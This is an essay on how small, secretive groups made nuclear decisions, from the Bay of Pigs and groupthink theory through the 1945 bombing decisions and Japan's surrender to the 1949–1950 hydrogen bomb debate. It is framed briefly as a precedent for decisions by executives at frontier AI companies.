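# Small-Group Decisions in Nuclear Crises as a Precedent for Decisions about AI

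## Small decision groups, groupthink and the influence of a leader

Since 1945, small groups around a president, a party leader or an army chief have usually made the decisions about nuclear weapons, including whether to use the atomic bomb, whether to build the hydrogen bomb and how far to push a confrontation with another nuclear power. Most of these groups worked in secret and knew little about what the other side intended. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these decisions closely to learn why able people sometimes choose so badly together. The decisions have recently become a possible precedent for artificial intelligence as well. At the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, a few executives and directors also make choices with effects far beyond their own group.

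A decision group consists of the people who take part in a choice and can change it. Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley told Congress when he chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch, but not in the chain of command. He would still have joined the conference about the president's order to make sure that the president was "fully informed". Because that information could change the president's mind, the chairman belongs to the decision group. The crews who turn the launch keys are outside it, as is an official who only receives a briefing. Groups also differ in their insulation, meaning how little contact they have with outside information, criticism and expertise.

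### Why so few people decide

Secrecy keeps decision groups small. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that Vice President Harry Truman learned the United States was building an atomic bomb only after Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Truman succeeded him. Because anyone who knows a secret might leak it, officials tell only those who need to know, which often excludes the person who could have spotted a mistake.

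Legal authority for the final decision then rests with one person, the president. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memorandum about the next bomb that it was not to be dropped on Japan without "express authority from the President". In September 1948 the National Security Council, made up of the president's senior foreign policy and defence officials, made this standing policy. Knight-Boyle argues that Truman wanted to restrain the generals; Truman said he did not propose to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop a bomb. Later governments kept the rule but justified it differently, and its defenders now cite the need to retaliate quickly.

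An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that he could see no logical reason for the arrangement: "History had given him this power." The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* describes much the same concentration of authority in almost every nuclear-armed state. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes two conflicting aims behind the debate over this arrangement. Governments want to rule out an accidental or unauthorised launch, but they also want to be certain they can launch, even after a surprise attack.

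A president has the least time to decide when missiles are already on their way. A missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of this to absorb the warning, review the options and choose. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". When no missiles are in the air, there is no need to hurry. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask the president why and would bring in other advisers. Most of the groups in the historical cases had days, weeks or months, so a shortage of minutes cannot explain why they were small, but secrecy and the leader's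 authority can.

Leaders who have the last word may still consult others before deciding. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of each president's experience with launch authority, reports that American presidents consulted their advisers about nuclear weapons but did not always take the advice. The way a leader runs a meeting therefore matters. Groupthink, the best-known theory of how meetings go wrong, grew out of a meeting that Kennedy ran.

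### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had approved the plan after a series of meetings with his advisers, and after the defeat he asked how they could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his theory, the American psychologist Irving Janis ruled out stupidity because the advisers included some of the most gifted people in the government. He looked at how they behaved as a group and compared the episode with other American disasters, such as the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor.

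Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when the members of a close group want agreement so much that the wish overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. In his account, they absorb the group's norms and stop criticising even in their own heads, rather than falling silent because they fear punishment. He thought they did this to protect one another's self-esteem and composure while sharing responsibility for a frightening choice.

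The theory takes the form of a causal chain, which Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, sets out in full. At its head stand the antecedents, the conditions that make groupthink likely. Cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, is the main one; Janis held it to be necessary but not sufficient. Four more concern how the group works:

- it is insulated;
- its leader promotes a view instead of staying impartial;
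- it has no methodical procedure for weighing options;
- its members resemble one another in background and outlook.

The remaining antecedents are stress from an outside threat and stress from a recent failure that has lowered the members' confidence. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, notes that Janis's 1972 version listed only cohesion, insulation, a biased leader and the lack of a set procedure, and that Janis added similarity among members and stress from outside threats after studying the Watergate cover-up.

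These conditions produce eight symptoms, including a shared illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality. Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide American responsibility for the invasion, even after news of the plan had begun to leak. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to a meeting, where Fulbright voiced his misgivings. Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking what anyone thought.

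The members also explain away warnings together and hold stereotypes of the enemy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the advisers wrongly assumed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings in support of the exiles. Janis conceded that poor intelligence deserved much of the blame, but he found that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners on these points.

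The last four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity: members censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity and push doubters to conform, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to the invasion in a memorandum to Kennedy but then said little in the meetings. At the decisive meeting, Kennedy asked each member for a vote but did not call on Schlesinger. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Schlesinger at a birthday party not to push further, because the president had made up his mind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk knew that three officials outside the group, including his own intelligence chief, strongly objected, but he did not pass on their objections.

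At the end of the chain come seven procedural defects, which make a bad outcome more likely without guaranteeing one. The members

- survey only a few alternatives, often just two;
- survey their objectives incompletely;
- fail to examine the risks of the course they prefer;
- never go back to the options they rejected early;
- make little effort to get information from experts;
- attend to facts that support their preference and pass over the rest;
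- work out no contingency plan.

To prevent groupthink, Janis proposed that a leader hold back his own preference at the start, invite outside experts to challenge the core members, set up a second group under a different chairman to work on the same question, and call a last meeting at which everyone airs remaining doubts. He admitted that these steps take time and risk leaks. Delay and leaks are especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, so his remedies conflict with the reasons for keeping the group small.

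Groupthink theory is less well established than it looks. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, point out that Janis left open whether groupthink needs every antecedent, grows stronger with each one, or depends on the particular mix, and no study they reviewed had confirmed the whole sequence. Explanations of the Bay of Pigs, the model case, also differ. Schlesinger knew he disagreed and later reproached himself for keeping quiet, which is different from absorbing the group's norms. Esser reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and classed the Bay of Pigs as compliance, in which people agree in public and dissent in private. According to Rose, Roderick Kramer read the declassified records and saw political calculation, not necessarily groupthink. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes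 a "runaway norm" that escalated within the group.

Ermarth's *Book reviews of Essence of Decision and Victims of Group Think* lists the explanations that participants and analysts gave: the administration had to act for political reasons, it was new and inexperienced, secrecy shut out people with expertise, and doubters were guarding their reputations. Janis rejected all of these as inadequate. He probably dismissed secrecy too quickly, because it is one of the main ways a group becomes insulated, and insulation is part of his own theory. The evidence about who kept quiet and who blocked a message seems solid. Their motives are much less certain, but they matter less for judging a procedure, because an objection that never reaches the group can't improve the decision, regardless of why it was withheld or blocked.

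### Procedure, personality or political culture

Janis emphasized the group's procedure. If he was right, the same people could choose better under different rules. He judged that Kennedy's advisers did well in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with nearly the same members as during the Bay of Pigs decision a year earlier. The leader and country were also the same, but the procedure had changed. However, Kennedy had also been humiliated by the Bay of Pigs, and a mistake in 1962 could have meant nuclear war, so the change in procedure was not the only difference.

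A rival explanation is the leader's personality. Writing about the war in Iran in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that President Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. This assumes that another president in the same war would be less dangerous. Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs is hard to explain by temperament alone. Janis thought that Kennedy probably raised more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room. But Kennedy also let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, before anyone could discuss it, so his scepticism had no effect.

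A third possible explanation is political culture, the beliefs and norms about politics that people in a country or its elite widely share. If political culture drives the choice, changing the leader makes little difference, because anyone who could have reached the post would hold the same assumptions.

To tell these explanations apart, one can put the same five questions to every case:

1. Who was in the room?
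2. What did they not know?
3. Which options did they never consider?
4. Who dissented, and with what effect?
5. Would a replacement have chosen differently?

The first four questions can be answered from minutes, memoirs and tapes where these survive. The fifth, the replacement test, is whether another plausible holder of the same post, with the same information, would have made a different choice. A pacifist would not count, for example, because one would not have become president in 1960. If the likely replacements would have chosen differently, the leader's personality mattered. If they would have made the same choice, it probably did not, but that doesn't show that political culture was the cause. The situation may have left little choice, or the same advisers may have steered any leader the same way. The political scientist Graham Allison, whose book on the missile crisis Ermarth reviewed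 alongside Janis's, added that large organisations often follow standard operating procedures, whoever is in charge.

Sometimes different presidents face the same question, which comes close to a test of how much a leader's personality matters. In 1950 Truman refused to give the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, a written promise to consult Britain before using atomic weapons. Dwight Eisenhower, a very different man from the other party, held the same position, and when he agreed to a consultation procedure in 1958 he made it depend on the circumstances at the time. Knight-Boyle finds that later presidents also refused any agreement that would limit their freedom to order a strike. Personality explains little of this consistency. Shared beliefs might explain it, and so might the advantage every president gains from keeping that freedom.

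A decision in a crisis is made only once, so testing the leader's influence on it means asking what would have happened under someone else. That influence is hard to isolate, because a different president would also have picked different advisers and faced an adversary who had judged him differently. The best available evidence is what likely replacements said at the time, before anyone knew the outcome, and what other people in the room urged on the same information. Even then, the answer is a matter of degree. Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election to Kennedy, was vice-president when the CIA began to plan the invasion of Cuba, and he would quite likely have gone ahead with it. Kennedy declined to send American aircraft to rescue the landing, and its fate may have depended on that choice. It is much harder to say whether Nixon would have sent them.

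## The decision to use the atomic bomb, 1945

Roosevelt's death on 12 April 1945 created something close to a real-life replacement test. Truman inherited Roosevelt's war, his advisers and his plan for the bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, gave Truman his first full briefing on 25 April. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, too short for anyone to absorb Groves's 23-page report. Groves wrote in the report that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

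Truman let the plan go ahead. Historians disagree about whether this was a decision, and *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) sets out their positions alongside the documents. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between diplomacy and force. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans. Norris seems closest to the evidence, because in the surviving minutes nobody asks the president to decide whether to use the bomb. Groves described the president's role as "noninterference" (quoted in Wellerstein, *What You May Not Know About Truman*).

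### What the committees discussed

Two committees worked out the details. Groves set up one of them, the Target Committee of officers and scientists, to choose the cities. Its members looked for urban areas more than three miles across and gave weight to the psychological effect of the attack. Few such cities were still intact, because the American air force in the Pacific was carrying out a plan to destroy all of Japan's major cities by the start of 1946. By late May the committee favoured the Kokura arsenal, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto, according to a government history published by OSTI, an office of the Department of Energy.

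Stimson created the Interim Committee in May, with Truman's approval, and chaired it himself. Its official task, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, was to advise on wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. The task did not include advising on whether to use the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* names the members: Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who held senior posts in wartime science; Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy; William Clayton of the State Department; and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. A scientific panel of four physicists advised them: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence; and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

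The Interim Committee met for about five hours on 31 May. They discussed how the weapons would develop, how to keep them secret, whether to tell the Soviet Union and what to do about "undesirable scientists". They also discussed how using the bomb could make the greatest psychological impression on Japan, and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Bernstein regards this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. Over lunch some of them considered demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before dropping it on a city, but they soon gave up the idea, partly because the bomb might fail and partly because the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site.

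The next day, executives from four companies that had worked on the project, including DuPont and Westinghouse, told the committee how long they thought other countries would need to catch up. By 6 June the committee's secretary had recorded a recommendation to attack "without prior warning".

The members did not seriously discuss at either meeting whether the United States should use the bomb at all. In Janis's terms, they surveyed very few alternatives, but groupthink need not have been the cause. The committee was only three weeks old, and it carried out the task Stimson had given it, which took the bomb's use for granted.

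Other officials asked whether Japan might surrender if the Allies changed their terms. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged Truman on 13 June to declare that Japan could keep its emperor. Stimson's assistant secretary, John McCloy, recalled after the war that he had proposed the same thing at the White House on 18 June and suggested telling Japan about the bomb if the offer failed. McCloy said that Byrnes quashed the idea. McCloy's recollection is weak evidence, since the minutes leave out that part of the meeting and in another account he asks, "Why not use the bomb?"

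The planners also knew little about radiation. Oppenheimer had warned Groves's deputy in May that radiation from a detonation would be dangerous. Groves nevertheless told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, a week before Hiroshima that troops could enter the area of the explosion within half an hour. Groves later dismissed reports from Japan of radiation sickness as propaganda.

### The dissent and where it stopped

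Most of the opposition came from scientists, whom the government had deliberately kept away from policy. In 1941 Roosevelt gave atomic policy to a small political committee. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Bush then told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy and just to help make the bomb. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the politicians spent so little time thinking about the subject.

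In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. Leo Szilárd, the physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, was one of the main contributors to the committee's report. The committee expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed that the weapon existed. They saw international control as the only alternative, and thought a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to achieve. Arthur Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a note in which he raised doubts about it but urged Stimson to study it.

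Four days later the scientific panel took the opposite side. In its report, published by Atomic Archive as *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the project before the bomb was used, but also recognised an obligation to help save American lives. The physicists could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Atomic Archive reports that the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. Stimson's assistant George Harrison did not summarise the Franck report for him until 26 June, five days after that meeting.

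The committee also recommended revoking the part of a wartime agreement that barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb without each other's consent. This veto was the nearest thing to an outside check on the decision. Britain gave its consent in early July.

Bard, a member of the committee, dissented in a memorandum on 27 June. He asked for a preliminary warning to Japan so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson the next day, but the plan did not change. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also made his case to Truman in person, but Bard later denied this and, according to Bernstein, the White House appointment logs support his denial.

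Szilárd made the last attempt, a petition dated 17 July. Burr counts about 68 signatories, while Ord counts Szilárd and 69 others. The signatories asked Truman to give Japan detailed surrender terms and to consider the danger of an arms race, but did not reject military use outright. Truman never saw the petition. Burr points out that he had already left to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, whereas Ord blames Byrnes, who opposed the petition. In Ord's account, it had to go through Byrnes to reach Truman. Byrnes had earlier told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. According to Ord, Groves later fired many of the signatories.

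This record largely supports the claim that expertise and access are not enough without the authority to make the decision. The Chicago scientists had expertise but little access. Bard had a seat on the committee but changed nothing. Even Stimson could not stop Truman and Byrnes, who controlled the text, from leaving a promise about the Japanese dynasty out of the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied demand for surrender. He raised both the promise and Kyoto with Truman on 24 July, and he did keep Kyoto off the target list. He treated the list as his own department's business, so he needed only the president's support.

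Scientists with no authority in America had influenced its government before, though. Szilárd helped to bring the idea of an atomic bomb to Roosevelt in 1939, and in 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British project, flew to America and pushed its stalled programme into action. But both were urging a government to acquire a weapon, which is probably easier than persuading it not to use one it has paid for. The officials also did not simply ignore the experts in 1945, since the four with the best access endorsed using the bomb. One of the four, Oppenheimer, later advised against the hydrogen bomb.

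### Kyoto and what Truman understood

Kyoto was near the top of the Target Committee's list, partly because the committee thought that educated people there would appreciate what the bomb meant. Stimson told Groves at the end of May that he would not allow it. Groves regarded this as interference and kept trying to restore the city to the list. At Potsdam, Stimson told Truman that destroying Kyoto would make the Japanese so bitter that they might side with the Russians after the war instead of the United States. Truman agreed emphatically. Wellerstein says in *News and Notes* that Stimson did not honeymoon in Kyoto, contrary to a popular explanation for his attachment to the city.

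Another secretary of war would probably have left Kyoto on the target list, since Groves and the committee both wanted it there and nobody else of Stimson's rank seems to have pressed to remove it. Stimson's removal of Kyoto is the clearest case in 1945 of one person's judgement changing the result. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the list and was bombed.

The argument over Kyoto may also have misled the president. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Some historians think he was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks he meant it, and that when Stimson contrasted Kyoto with Hiroshima, Truman thought he was contrasting a city with a military base. In this interpretation, Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August,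 two days after the attack.

Truman may not have expected the second bomb either. Stimson had shown him a telegram with dates for bombs of the "tested type", the plutonium design tested in New Mexico on 16 July. One would be ready about 6 August and another about 24 August. The telegram did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which was ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb and destroyed Hiroshima. Anyone who didn't notice that the dates covered only the "tested type" would have expected one bomb and then a pause of more than two weeks.

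Groves drafted the strike order, and General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July. Handy (1945), in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, directs crews to drop more bombs after the first attack "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so no second decision was required. The order cites the approval of Stimson and Marshall but not the president's. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the order.

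Wellerstein acknowledges that he is interpreting an incomplete record, and some evidence counts against his reading. On 6 June Stimson had briefed Truman on the Interim Committee's conclusions and shared his doubts about bombing cities, so Truman had some warning of what the targets were, whether or not he took it in. If Wellerstein is right, Truman shared responsibility for the failure with others, because he was the only person who could stop the plan and nobody checked that he understood it.

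On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for use after 17 or 18 August, about a week early. Marshall replied with the note reserving its use to the president. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein calls this Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb during the war. Truman had not ruled out using another, however. According to National Geographic (2020), on 14 August, hours before he heard of Japan's final surrender, he ruefully told a British diplomat that he would have to order a third attack.

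Most people who could plausibly have been president in 1945 would probably have let the first attack go ahead. Byrnes, who had been a leading candidate for vice-president in 1944, wanted to use the bomb and opposed concessions to Japan. It is harder to tell how much the halt to atomic bombing depended on Truman himself. He was clearly horrified, but Japan's first surrender offer had also arrived on 10 August, which would have given any president a reason to wait.

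### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Three years earlier, in the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists had to judge whether a nuclear explosion might end life on earth. Oppenheimer had gathered them at Berkeley to study bomb designs. Edward Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and he realised that the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere, and hydrogen in the oceans might fuse too. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a risk.

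Hans Bethe, another member of the group, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus. In the Scientific American interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer were quickly convinced too. Teller then worked on the problem at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin.

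They compared how fast fusion would produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it, mainly as radiation. The reaction can spread only if production is faster. Even when they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than seemed likely, the losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains at every temperature, and the ratio was that low only at temperatures far beyond those of a fission bomb. Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, and remained classified until 1973.

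"Three in a million" comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975 and that Bethe wrote a rebuttal. Bethe held that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely improbable. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* quotes Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was sick of the issue by then and was playing down the concerns that lingered in 1945.

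Bethe is probably right that the three-in-a-million figure was never a real estimate. Comparing energy gains with losses doesn't produce a probability. Such a figure could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone calculated that chance.

The physicists could certainly make mistakes. Ord compares their work with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of five megatons because they assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. It did, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Those scientists had spent much longer on their calculation and knew more about the reactions involved than the physicists did in 1942, so nobody in 1942 could reasonably have claimed to be nearly certain that the bomb was safe. Wartime secrecy also ruled out external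 review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Ord suggests that a separate team should have repeated the analysis and that another should have made the strongest case for not proceeding. The project could have done both without telling any outsiders.

### The deadlock in Tokyo

In Japan, the decision to surrender rested with the six inner members of the Supreme War Council. They could act only if they were unanimous. According to the historian Richard Frank, writing for the National WWII Museum, they met on the morning of 9 August for the first time since the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet forces had attacked Manchuria overnight, and news of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting.

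Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki and Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai wanted to accept the Potsdam Declaration on one condition, that Japan keep its imperial institution. Army Minister Korechika Anami and the two chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda, insisted on three more: that Japan disarm its own forces, conduct any war crimes trials itself and not be occupied. Surrender required all six men to agree but continuing to fight did not, so the deadlock prolonged the war.

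The army had also ignored a warning. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, recounts a meeting in late July at which an officer predicted that the Soviet Union might attack as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who headed the army's war guidance division, replied that Stalin was "not so stupid" as to attack so hastily. Tanemura's division had closer ties to the centre of the General Staff, and his view prevailed. When the attack came, the government still hoped that Moscow would mediate a peace.

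Suzuki told the emperor's adviser, Koichi Kido, that the council had agreed on the four conditions, presumably because this was the most that all six could accept. A former prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and other senior figures then persuaded Emperor Hirohito that the Allies would treat such an offer as a refusal. They arranged a conference in his presence, to be held just before midnight. Each side stated its case, and the emperor, in an unprecedented intervention, chose the single condition. The council and cabinet then made his choice official policy. When the Allies replied that the emperor would be subordinate to the occupation commander, the ministers split again, and he had to intervene again on 14 August.

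Frank and Hasegawa disagree about why the emperor chose to surrender. Frank cites the emperor's own explanations at the time, which were that he had lost faith in the army's plan to defend the home islands and feared further bombing and a revolt at home. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack mattered more, because it ended the hope of mediation. He notes that the council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet attack. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Suzuki had asked for a meeting the evening before the attack and officials had already arranged one for the next morning. Hasegawa also argues that Japan would have made the same decision without the Nagasaki bomb. Frank disagrees, because a second bomb undermined the argument that the Americans had no arsenal of such weapons.

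In both accounts the emperor's intervention was indispensable, though a small circle around him had prepared it. Junior officers still tried to seize the palace that night, but failed. The commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who together led at least a quarter of all Japanese servicemen, declared that they would not comply and gave way only after Hirohito sent personal emissaries.

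## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) that American scientists had predicted at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American test, but it still astonished most officials and members of Congress. Many had counted on the American monopoly to offset the much larger armies of the communist countries.

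Most of the proposed responses amounted to making more and better atomic bombs. But on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The commission was the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development.

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light nuclei, mainly deuterium, which requires temperatures so high that an atomic bomb is needed to ignite the fuel. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. The commission expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet knew how to build one, and the design that American scientists were studying in 1949 turned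 out to be unworkable.

### What the scientific advisers recommended

The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, whose technical advice it had almost always followed. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Conant, who had served on the Interim Committee in 1945, and Fermi. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

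None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) still supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for more fissionable material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and it strongly favoured work on the "booster", which burns a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. It judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years. York cites this estimate to counter the later charge that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection.

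The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley also signed. They thought a Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that the American stock of atomic bombs was large enough for reprisals if the Soviets built and used a Super, and that the United States could set an example by holding back.

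Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. Such a pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a Super worked without testing one, and other countries could probably detect the test.

### From a divided commission to a seven-minute meeting

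The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the weapon at that time, as recorded in its *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), sent to Truman on 9 November. The majority consisted of David Lilienthal, who was the chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Lilienthal argued that Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap route to security. Smyth thought that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a programme running at full speed.

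Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or looked unpromising, they wanted him to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly on it.

Two weeks later, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) recommended proceeding at the highest priority and no longer mentioned an approach to Moscow. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also corrected the commission's 9 November warning to Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere; new studies put the number at many hundreds.

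Truman referred the question to a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Eleven of the thirteen advisers and commissioners who had given their views had opposed committing to the weapon at that point. On the committee, only Lilienthal opposed it, while Johnson was in favour and Acheson was undecided.

The fullest account of what followed is by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, in The New York Review of Books (1982). He reports that the three men met only twice, and that the first meeting was so stormy that Acheson afterwards negotiated with the other two separately. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviets to hold back, and neither man gave him a solid reason. Meanwhile, according to Oxford University Press's blog, Johnson bypassed the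 other two and sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 19 January Truman had decided that the paper "made good sense".

Acheson had drafted a recommendation to investigate whether the weapon was feasible. To satisfy Johnson, he removed a paragraph that would have deferred the decision on development. He also added a call for a general review of military and foreign policy to satisfy Lilienthal, who had hoped the review would delay the decision, but Truman ordered the investigation and the review on the same day. The review produced the National Security Council paper *NSC 68*, which became the standard statement of American Cold War policy.

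The committee saw Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes. Truman cut short Lilienthal's statement of regret and did not read the supporting analysis. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In another version he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Neither version is a verbatim record, but both suggest that Truman had already made up his mind.

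### How secrecy affected the decision

Only a few people took part in the debate, and some of them lacked basic facts. George Kennan, who led policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had or how powerful they were, so he could not judge what a hydrogen bomb would add. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew about the proposal, and the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied hard for it. Most other members of Congress had no part in the debate.

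A senator mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television on 1 November, but the press didn't pick it up for almost three weeks. Detailed articles appeared only in mid-January. Truman was furious and pressed for a quick decision so that he could act before a public debate began.

The two sides disagreed about whether this secrecy was necessary. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that so many scientists knew the general principles that public discussion would reveal no secrets. The majority wanted him to publish his decision with some facts about the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wanted the highest level of secrecy for any decision about the weapon.

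Secrecy helped the bomb's supporters. Both sides had access to secret information, but only the supporters used it to campaign. The scientific advisers accepted an order not to discuss their recommendations, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to their opponents. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and hinted at trouble in Congress if Truman refused.

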